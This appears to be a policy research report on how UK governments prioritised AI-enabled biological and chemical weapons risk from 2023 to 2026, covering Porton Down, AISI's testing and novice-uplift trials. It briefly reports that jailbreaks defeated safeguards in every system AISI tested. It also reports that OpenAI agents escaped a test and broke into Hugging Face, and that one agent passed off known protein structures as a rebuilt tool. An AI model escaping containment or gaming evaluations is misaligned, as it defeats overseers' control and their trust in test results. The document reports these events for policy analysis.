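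This experience would be useful for judging an AI model. If a model produces an explanation of how to overcome a problem in making a weapon, a civilian team can compare it with published science, but the most important details may never have been published. Porton's scientists can draw on secret research and handle the real agents in secure laboratories. They are also much better placed to know whether the problem has stopped real weapons programmes or is one that any competent chemist would solve quickly. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*, says these risks are hard to assess partly because "much of the relevant research is classified".

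Defence scientists have no such advantage in drawing out a language model's full capabilities or measuring how much it helps a beginner. Those tasks call for AI researchers and controlled trials.

### What the laboratory did after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, a few miles from Porton Down, after someone poisoned them with a nerve agent. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told the Commons that Porton Down had identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a group that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Its scientists had taken at most eight days to identify a weapon that few laboratories in the world could have recognised.

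May said it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible, citing the identification of the nerve agent, Russia's ability to make Novichoks and its record of state-sponsored killings. When Moscow offered no credible explanation, she expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than 20 other countries later expelled Russian diplomats too. The defence secretary also promised £48 million for a new chemical weapons defence centre at Porton Down.

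Some ministers then overstated the laboratory's findings. Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, gave a German broadcaster the impression that Porton Down's scientists had confirmed that the poison came from Russia. On 3 April Gary Aitkenhead, Dstl's chief executive, told Sky News that its scientists had identified the agent but not its precise source, and that the government had used other information to reach its conclusion. Nine days later, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, confirmed Britain's identification of the agent.

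The response to the 2018 Salisbury attack is good evidence that ministers listen to Porton Down and act quickly on its findings, but it is a poor guide to how they would have used the laboratory on AI. Porton Down's scientists had a sample to analyse from a crime that had already happened, whereas ministers in 2023 needed a forecast of what future models might let people do, which no laboratory test could have supplied. Salisbury was also a chemical attack, probably by a state with decades of experience, while Sunak's government worried mostly about terrorists and criminals with little expertise.

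### The risk that officials already had on file

The UK government published its first Biological Security Strategy in July 2018, less than five months after the Skripals collapsed. The strategy brought natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks into a single plan. It relied on the 2015 National Security Risk Assessment, a secret government study that ranked threats by likelihood and impact. Officials had put a major health crisis, such as pandemic flu, in the top tier and a biological attack in the second, because they thought an attack was unlikely but potentially very damaging.

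Officials expected most attackers in Britain to keep using knives, vehicles, guns and home-made explosives. But they warned that technology and "the spread of scientific knowledge online" could give more people access to the tools for a biological attack. They singled out the dark web as a source of expertise, materials and equipment. They did not list AI among their assumptions, but their reasoning was close to what Sandbrink and others later applied to chatbots. The British state had worried about easier access to dangerous knowledge for at least five years before the Bletchley summit.

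The worry grew in 2021, when a government review of defence and foreign policy judged it likely that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. Officials who accepted that forecast needed little new evidence to take an interest in a technology that might help terrorists carry one out.

The National Risk Register is the public version of the secret risk assessment. The August 2023 edition, published three months before the summit, listed AI among the "chronic" risks, which are long-term problems that gradually weaken a country. Its examples of AI risks were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness. The register would have been an obvious place to mention biological weapons if the officials who compile it had already concluded that they were a leading danger from AI.

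### What the government learned from COVID-19

In 2018 the government described Britain as "globally renowned for the quality of our preparedness planning". COVID-19 arrived about eighteen months later, and in 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that Britain had been badly prepared, partly because its plans were for influenza. Britain's experience shows that institutions can have a risk category, experts and a plan and still be unprepared.

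By June 2023 the pandemic had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The government cited an estimate that its COVID-19 measures would eventually cost £376 billion, about 250 years of biosecurity spending at the 2023 rate of £1.5 billion a year. After losses on that scale, it was much easier to argue for government spending on unlikely biological disasters.

The pandemic also moved biological security closer to the centre of government. In 2018 the security minister at the Home Office was responsible for reporting on the strategy to the National Security Council. In 2023 the deputy prime minister took charge. By then the Cabinet Office had the National Situation Centre, set up in 2021 to give ministers up-to-date information in a crisis.

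The practical lessons in the 2023 strategy mainly concerned disease. Officials wanted to share data sooner, test sewage for viruses, expand diagnostic testing quickly and have vaccines ready within 100 days. They could plan all of these measures without considering chatbots. COVID-19 probably made ministers more receptive to a warning about AI and biology, but no more likely to identify the risk themselves.

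### What the June 2023 strategy says about AI

The strategy runs to more than 130 pages and presents AI mostly as beneficial. Officials wanted British AI companies to help develop tests, vaccines and treatments. They noted that drug companies built around AI had 18 products in clinical trials by October 2022, up from none in 2020, citing a report co-written by Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the Taskforce the month the strategy was published. They also gave two pages to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-prediction system, and mentioned that the company had consulted more than 30 experts, including some in biosecurity, before releasing it.

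The warning about AI takes up one sentence. Officials wrote that combining biology with robotics, machine learning and AI "has paved the way for automated approaches to biology, creating new cyberbiosecurity risk". Cyberbiosecurity covers problems that arise where computers and biology meet, such as hackers interfering with laboratory equipment or stealing genetic data. They cited two academic papers for the sentence, from 2018 and 2019, well before ChatGPT was released.

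Just before this, officials described "new, potentially extreme risks" from science and technology, but their example was synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a new pathogen. Their main paragraph on deliberate misuse attributed the risk to the amount of information online and the growing number of skilled researchers. They did not mention AI in that paragraph, and they did not discuss a beginner getting help from a language model anywhere in the document.

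This is the best public evidence that the alarm did not come from the biodefence apparatus. The strategy was the government's main statement on biological threats, with contributions from departments across Whitehall. It came out more than two months after the AI white paper mentioned "AI biosecurity risks", and a week after Clifford talked about bioweapons on television. If Britain's biological security officials had been pressing ministers about chatbots that spring, the strategy would probably have given the subject more than a sentence.

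A document like this takes months to agree, and much of the text may be older than the public excitement about AI. But it describes a global health plan the government launched in May, so officials were still updating it that spring. They had time to add a paragraph on language models, and either did not think of it or did not think it important enough. They may also have left sensitive concerns out of a public document, although they were willing to describe the dangers of synthetic DNA.

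The AI institute's work did later fit under the strategy's goal of "responsible innovation". Two years on, the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) listed the institute's testing for chemical and biological misuse as an achievement under the strategy, although the strategy had not promised it.

### Dstl in the papers of 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce published two progress reports before the summit, and neither mentions Dstl. The second report's list of partners includes Gryphon Scientific and RAND but no British defence laboratory.

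In the summit's main discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government thanked eight expert reviewers by name. They included Bengio and Christiano from the Taskforce's board, several other AI researchers, a safety engineer and a researcher on technology and national security. None was known for work on chemical or biological weapons, although the paper's section on misuse began with those weapons.

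After the summit, the AI Safety Institute said it had chosen its first testing priorities through "engagement across industry and academia". Chemical and biological abilities were one of its two priorities for misuse, and cyber attacks were the other. Staff may also have consulted defence scientists, but they did not say so.

Dstl's influence is most likely to be found in Annex B, the summit paper that drew on intelligence assessments, because Dstl's hazard assessments feed into intelligence work. Yet Annex B expressed less alarm about biology than the government's other papers. In it, the UK government judged that AI was more likely to worsen existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. If Dstl did contribute, it may have urged the government not to overstate the risk.

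### The partnership announced in 2025

Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study, and said it would work with Dstl "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". This is clear evidence of a role for Dstl, but it describes future work and came fifteen months after the institute opened.

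The institute was also to work with the wider national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of universities, companies, departments and intelligence agencies. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, the government launched the laboratory in November 2024 to strengthen Britain's cyber resilience. So Dstl is the only one of the three organisations with expertise in biological weapons.

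Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the security community. Both remarks suggest that some cooperation had started earlier. That cooperation could have been with GCHQ, whose head had been on the Taskforce's board from the beginning, so the remarks don't establish whether Dstl was involved.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw a different purpose in the change. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* described the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and pointed out that big AI companies were putting their models into national security work at the time. That is a reasonable concern about the general direction of policy, but the announcement gave Dstl the job of assessing risks and did not mention military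 uses.

The AI Security Institute's recruitment is further evidence of close links with the secret parts of government. Its *Expression of Interest* notice for the Chem Bio team requires Developed Vetting, the highest common level of British security clearance, needed for regular access to top secret material. For most other jobs the institute requires only a basic check, though it strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. It evidently expects its chemical and biological specialists to see information that most of their colleagues do not.

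Some of that information may well come from Porton Down, but the notice refers only to "partners across government", so the source could instead be intelligence agencies. The requirement also doesn't show who made biology a priority, because a government that had taken the idea from AI companies would still want to vet the people testing for biological misuse.

There is also little evidence of what the partnership has produced. In its 2025 progress report on biological security, the UK government described the institute's testing and Dstl's work separately and named no joint study. Dstl's main achievement in the report was a consortium of ten laboratories for microbial forensics, which ministers had funded with just over £1 million. The consortium's work would help investigators after an AI-assisted attack, but it would not help anyone find out whether a chatbot could assist with one.

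A later parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, made the division of responsibility a little clearer. The minister said that the science department did not set thresholds for dangerous AI abilities in risk areas belonging to other departments, and named the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. The AI Security Institute's job was to supply evidence. By June 2026 the institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the Biological Security Strategy.

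### Raising the alarm, judging the risk and carrying out the policy

Dstl could have influenced policy by warning ministers about AI, advising them on whether other people's warnings were sound, or helping to carry out the policy ministers chose. There is good public evidence only for the last of these, and it starts in February 2025.

Dstl probably also gave advice on the risk in 2023. Its job includes advising on chemical and biological threats, and the three security officials on the Taskforce's board knew they could consult it. It would have been odd for the government to put these weapons at the top of a prime minister's speech without asking anyone at Porton Down. This is an inference from how Whitehall normally works, and no published document confirms it.

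The case that Dstl raised the alarm is much weaker, though not hopeless. Defence scientists elsewhere had taken an interest in AI before ChatGPT. The demonstration that produced 40,000 toxic molecules began when the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's equivalent of Porton Down, invited the researchers to a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. Porton's chemists very probably knew about the results once they appeared in 2022, and could have told ministers. But the people known to have raised the subject publicly in 2023 were Clifford, the AI companies and outside researchers. Sunak said that he had acted on warnings from AI developers. If defence scientists had warned him too, he had every reason to mention it, because their support would have made his case more convincing.

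Secrecy makes all of this uncertain. The 2025 progress report says that it omits some work for reasons of national security, and a warning from Porton Down about a new route to weapons is the kind of thing officials would keep secret. But the government named Dstl as a partner in 2025. The Taskforce had also publicly named the director of GCHQ as an adviser, so it was open about its links with the intelligence agencies.

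The Taskforce's silence about Dstl in 2023 is therefore some evidence against a formal partnership. If the Taskforce had a 50% chance of naming Dstl if the laboratory was a leading partner, and no chance if it was not, then finding no mention should halve the odds that it was one. The silence hardly affects the chance that someone at Porton Down gave a private briefing, because the government would almost never have published that.

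## What has the AI Security Institute found in its chemical and biological tests?

The AI Security Institute's tests support part of the case ministers made in 2023. AI models have since become much better at biology, about when the government's analysts expected. But the largest public trial of beginners in a laboratory found no clear sign that AI helped them finish difficult work, and the institute has published too little about its own laboratory studies to settle the question.

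### How the Chem Bio team tests a model

The institute's Chem Bio team, led by Sophie Rose, gives AI models and human experts the same questions and compares their scores. Specialists write the questions, and the institute keeps them private, which makes the answers less likely to appear in a model's training data.

A model may answer short questions well and still be unable to plan an experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, described in December 2024 how the institute tests for this. The model has to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and a marker checks whether anything essential is missing. Sandbrink, who was now helping the government to measure the risks, had called them largely speculative in 2023.

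In other tests, the model has to do part of a design task itself, and can search the web and run scientific software. The team also runs uplift studies, in which beginners attempt a task with or without AI. Staff pose as attackers to look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The team passes its findings to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

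### The first results, in May 2024

The institute published its first results six months after it opened. AISI (2024) described questions ranging from textbook biology to knowledge available only from specialist papers or laboratory experience. Some were about automating laboratory work or paying someone else to do it, and some were worded like a beginner's requests for help.

The findings were modest. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that models could supply knowledge with both good and harmful uses in some fields, and struggled in others. Basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. He compared the main worry at the time to "a more advanced, uncensored version of search", and expected a bigger change if AI agents learned to carry out tasks for their users.

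The institute had tested what models knew but had not compared people who used them with people who did not. Its results therefore did not settle whether a chatbot offered more than a web search, a question officials had left open in October 2023. Outside research had not settled it either. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published studies and judged them to be at an early stage, often speculative, or weak in their methods and openness.

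### Two years of testing, published in December 2025

Until late 2025 AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The first public overview came out on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). Officials described the earlier discussion of AI as "often driven by speculation and a lack of rigorous evidence" in the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They meant the wider debate, but the government's own 2023 statements were a large part of that debate in Britain.

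AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models. To test knowledge, the institute used two sets of over 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in 2022, overtook them at the start of 2024 and were about 60 per cent above them by 2025. The models' scores therefore rose from about 23 per cent to about 61 per cent.

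The claim "better than experts" needs qualifying. The experts had to answer questions across a wide field, and a virologist who answered only virology questions would presumably have scored above 38 per cent. The institute also accepted professional experience in place of a doctorate, such as four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background might know a lot about weapons treaties but little about why an experiment has failed.

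The results on troubleshooting are more worrying, because Rose had told peers that chatbots might help most there. Human experts scored 44 per cent on the biology questions about failed experiments. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best models now score about 83 per cent. By mid-2025 models were also giving better advice than experts from photographs of laboratory work, which matters to a beginner who cannot describe what has gone wrong.

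Models did less well at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the sequences they needed online, even from vague instructions, but they struggled to produce a complete and correct design. AISI still thought AI might cut the work from weeks to days.

### What "almost five times" means

The best-known finding comes from a test in which people with no scientific training had to write a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet. AISI gave a range of 2.8 to 7.9, presumably the 95 per cent confidence interval, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

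The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures, and such a ratio usually exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give the AI group a success rate of 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82 per cent, only 1.6 times as high. Several readers took the result to mean that AI made success almost five times as likely, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* put it that way, for example. That reading is roughly right only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI. AISI published neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so nobody outside can work out which case applies.

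"Feasible" was also a fairly low standard. The institute marked protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. A feasible protocol had no such gap, but a beginner could still fail to carry it out. When the institute tested models by themselves, AI systems did the marking, and they may favour AI-written text. Staff guarded against this by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. Transformer reported that the institute had also tested the novices' advantage in a laboratory, which goes further than AISI's own account.

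The institute's evidence from its own laboratory studies is much weaker. AISI reported that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no results for a comparison group. Some of these beginners might have succeeded with a search engine instead. The most determined participants may also have asked the model more questions and worked harder in the lab, so the AI may not have caused their success.

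### The trial of 153 beginners

Two months later, researchers in the United States published a much more informative laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without a teacher for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading AI models of summer 2025. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

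Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source.

This result seriously undermines the view that high test scores prove beginners can do dangerous work, but it is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

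A higher share of the people with AI also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that mid-2025 models gave a modest benefit in lab work, and it makes a fivefold benefit very unlikely.

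AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised beginners' accuracy on difficult biology tests from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. AISI's finding about protocols is a similar kind of result, since writing a protocol is also desk work. There is little other public evidence from laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared volunteers who used ChatGPT with others who used the internet, but Hong and colleagues class it as a pilot with ten participants or fewer.

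| Study | What beginners did | With AI | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, desk study | Wrote a protocol for recovering a virus | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | Success rate unpublished |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Took biology tests on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| AISI, laboratory studies | Hard laboratory tasks | Some succeeded; numbers unpublished | No figures |
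| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | Three stages of laboratory work | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Hong and colleagues, one task | Grew cells | 68.8% succeeded | 55.3% succeeded |

### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

Sceptics have a good explanation for this pattern, which is that AI supplies information but the hard part is the physical work. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took this view in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in 2025, arguing that AI does not remove the barriers between designing something biological on a computer and physically producing it. But the report mainly covered specialised design tools. A chatbot that can explain why an experiment failed is helping with production, so AISI's troubleshooting results bear directly on those barriers.

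A reanalysis of the American trial complicates the sceptics' explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with other researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the AI models had often given wrong advice about a step that people could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI began the hands-on part of that task with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had failed before their bench skills could make a difference.

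This fits AISI's finding that the models of 2025 struggled to complete a plasmid design. It also means the trial may soon be out of date, because Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. But it does not show that better advice would have produced many more successes. Most of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and those 29 may have been the most able participants to begin with.

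*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, goes further and warns against treating inexperience as a form of security, since misuse might need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But if beginners can learn a skill from videos, they have less need of AI to learn it. SecureBio also builds tests of AI's biological abilities and works with AISI, so it has an interest in the risk being seen as worth measuring.

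AISI had addressed part of the sceptics' argument before the trial came out, acknowledging in December 2025 that success in controlled tests might not carry over to the real world. It added that it might be underestimating the models, because its staff did not always have the time or access to get the best out of them. Alex Anwyl-Irvine, a contributor to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), sat on the trial's advisory board. Both of AISI's caveats are fair, but together they leave a wide range of possible risk, which only larger laboratory trials with newer models would narrow.

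### The newer evidence from 2026

AISI promised regular editions of its Trends Report but apparently had not published a second by early December 2026. Some findings in the news that autumn were older than they seemed. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) led with the December 2025 results on biology questions and plasmid design.

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* provides newer evidence on related tasks, again done on a computer. Recent models matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical procedures, but had more mixed results on tasks that called for creativity.

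AISI's main new result concerns biological design tools, which Sandbrink had treated as a separate danger from chatbots. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents could build such tools themselves. Each agent got training data, 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, and either the summary or the full text of a scientific paper. The researchers then compared what it built with the original tool.

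The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, matched a commercial molecule-design program and beat a well-known protein-design program, each on one chosen measure. No agent clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. One seemed to, but it had compiled a list of known protein structures and returned those. The average cost per attempt ranged from about $13 to $31.

The agents had aimed at a single score, so a higher score does not mean a better tool, and some may have remembered published code from their training. None of the three tests involved making a weapon. But if an agent can rebuild a program from its description, keeping a dangerous program private gives less protection. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI found that another safeguard, removing risky data before training, worked well on protein models that anyone can download, but that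 further training might undo its effect.

### What ministers could learn from the tests

The results show that the government's 2023 forecasts were right about the direction of change and roughly right about the timing. Officials had thought that the next models might lower some barriers, with any extra risk probably coming after 2025. When Sunak put chemical and biological weapons first in October 2023, no model had yet beaten AISI's experts on biology questions, and models did not begin to write feasible protocols until late 2024. His decision was still a bet, because he could not have known how fast the models would improve.

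Ministers could not tell from the tests whether biology deserved to come before cyber attacks. In 2025 the best models outperformed experts on biology questions but completed only half of the cyber tasks that AISI set at apprentice level. This does not mean that biology was the greater danger, because a criminal can use a working computer attack immediately, whereas someone with a good biological protocol still needs materials, equipment and skill. Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, makes this gap between test scores and actual risk the main subject of his review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

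A test of a model also cannot show how many people want to use it for an attack. Ministers depend on the intelligence agencies and the AI companies for that information. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic had identified five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its Claude models for biological work with possible weapons applications, but it did not claim that any of these people meant harm.

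Ministers got their most practical information from the tests of safeguards. In every system it tested, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of forbidden request. But getting dangerous biological answers took 10 minutes of effort with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Biological misuse was among the best-defended subjects, and AISI attributed such differences mostly to how much work companies had done on their defences. The government therefore had a reason to keep pressing companies, even while the size of the risk was uncertain.

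Pressure on those companies has a limited effect, because users can easily strip the safeguards from models they download. AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. With a gap that short, good safeguards on the leading models would delay wide access to a dangerous ability by less than a year, leaving the government little time to strengthen other defences, such as screening DNA orders.

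## Why did the priority last through two changes of prime minister?

In October 2026 ministers announced one of those other defences, a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. By then the prime minister had changed twice. Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, replaced Rishi Sunak in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026.

Under Sunak's two successors, work on biological misuse gained money, a second institution and the public backing of the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, which suggests it was more than his personal concern. But it did lose first place. Sunak had put chemical and biological weapons at the top of his list of dangers and loss of control at the bottom, and by the end of November 2026 Burnham was talking mainly about loss of control.

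### Starmer's ministers dropped bias and kept biology

Starmer's government published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in October 2024, three months after taking office. Under the voluntary guidance, suppliers should check the genetic sequence and the customer, and customers should buy from suppliers that do so. The Biosecurity Leadership Council was already advising on screening in April 2024, when Sunak was prime minister, so the new ministers were finishing inherited work that they could have shelved.

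Peter Kyle, then science secretary, made a more deliberate choice in February 2025 when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding paper had included bias in one of its four areas for testing. Chemical and biological weapons remained in its remit and came first in the list of risks, and the institute gained a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Even without new money, this gave biology a larger share of a narrower remit.

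Donald Trump's new administration probably influenced Kyle's choice of topics. It was openly impatient with talk of AI safety, and three days earlier both Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. British and American officials could still work together on weapons and cyber attacks. In 2023 Sunak had found biological weapons to be a subject on which China and the United States could agree, and the subject was just as convenient for a government that wanted to stay close to Trump.

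The priority also survived when Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall in September 2025, although the loss of one minister's interest might have ended it. By then the people responsible for biodefence had also taken up the risk from AI. The Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 had included only one sentence on the subject. The UK Government warned in its July 2026 annual report on the strategy that AI, DNA synthesis and laboratory robots were together giving people "greater access to the necessary skills and knowledge" for high-risk research. Darren Jones, the minister who wrote the foreword, named defences against AI-assisted biological threats as one aim of a new approach to disease surveillance. British officials had also presented papers on AI to the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

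Officials' plans for legislation were more tentative. They promised to "scope options to legislate" on several matters, including the dual-use risks of AI in biology, where the same abilities can serve both medicine and weapons. They gave no date, saying only that they would do this "as soon as parliamentary time allows". They also promised to decide within a year whether the guidance on DNA screening should become law. They had surveyed suppliers and customers to see how many were following it, but did not give the result.

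The AI companies' commitments were voluntary as well. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Starmer's government had kept biological misuse among its priorities for two years without passing a law about it.

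### Cyber attacks on Monday, bioweapons on Tuesday

Burnham's ministers began with cyber attacks and autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Most of the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, concern these two dangers, and none of the four headline measures was about biology. Officials would extend two pilot projects that had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems. They would also prepare for serious incidents involving agents and look at how to identify and report near misses.

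In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. This gave ministers a recent event to respond to, and Onwurah had asked Narayan what the government made of it. A biological attack carried out with AI might have put biology on the same list, but none had happened.

The next day Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to Britain. His greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists would use it to make biological weapons, perhaps with entirely new germs, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). AFP's headline was *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026).

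MI5 had caught people using AI for the less dramatic purpose of improving their reconnaissance and methods of attack. McCallum, like Sunak in 2023, was ranking dangers by how bad they could be rather than how often he saw them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, Farah Pandith, a specialist in extremism, argued that he had made too little of a more ordinary problem, the algorithms that help to radicalise young people online. She did approve of MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

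McCallum's speech helps to explain why the priority lasted. By 2026 the concern had a powerful supporter in MI5, which does not depend on the AI Security Institute's budget or the favour of a particular science secretary and would outlast both. But if MI5 relies on the institute's tests and the companies' reports to learn what the newest models can do, its warning partly repeats their evidence.

### What the October money was for

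Later that month, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, the Treasury announced £415 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and the AI Security Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the new AI Biosecurity Lab.

| Purpose | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Public money |
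| Cyber defence | £130 million | Public money |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Public money |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, from OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, and access to models |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, from Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

Biosecurity received 40 per cent of the public money, more than either cyber defence or the institute, and some of the institute's share will also pay for chemical and biological tests. In 2023 the evidence that biology was a priority had come from speeches and remits. The October package is the first clear sign in the budget that biology ranked as high as cyber attacks.

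The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the Lab as a venture worth up to £300 million, but only a third of that is cash. The total includes credits for using the companies' own models, which the Lab cannot spend on a virologist's salary or a freezer. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, since a company normally charges more for a model than it costs to run.

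The contributions are still useful. Such a laboratory will need a lot of computing, and the "trusted access" that both companies promised presumably means their filters will not block legitimate work on dangerous pathogens. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will also take part, though the government did not state the value of their help.

The Lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. It will first work on detecting new threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office called it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation, but this exaggerates, since SecureBio was already testing AI models' biological abilities. The AI Security Institute will continue to run such tests, which are not among the Lab's first tasks. The institute tries to find out whether AI makes the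 release of a pathogen more likely, while the Lab's work should help after a pathogen has been released or has emerged naturally.

The government announced the Lab on 24 October, at most about three months after Burnham became prime minister. Agreeing a budget and a partnership with two American companies usually takes longer than that, so officials had probably started the work under Starmer. If so, Burnham's part was to approve and fund a plan he could easily have cancelled.

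### The letter to Burnham

On 29 November the institute's two directors warned the prime minister about a different danger in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up the work. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

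The next day, Burnham read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Both were about the speed of AI development and human control. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange. Burnham's main example of present harm was cyber attacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and the Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a serious attack the week before.

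He did not mention biological weapons in that exchange. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of his plans, does not mention them either. The closest it comes is the last of his four principles, that AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". He aims to secure an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

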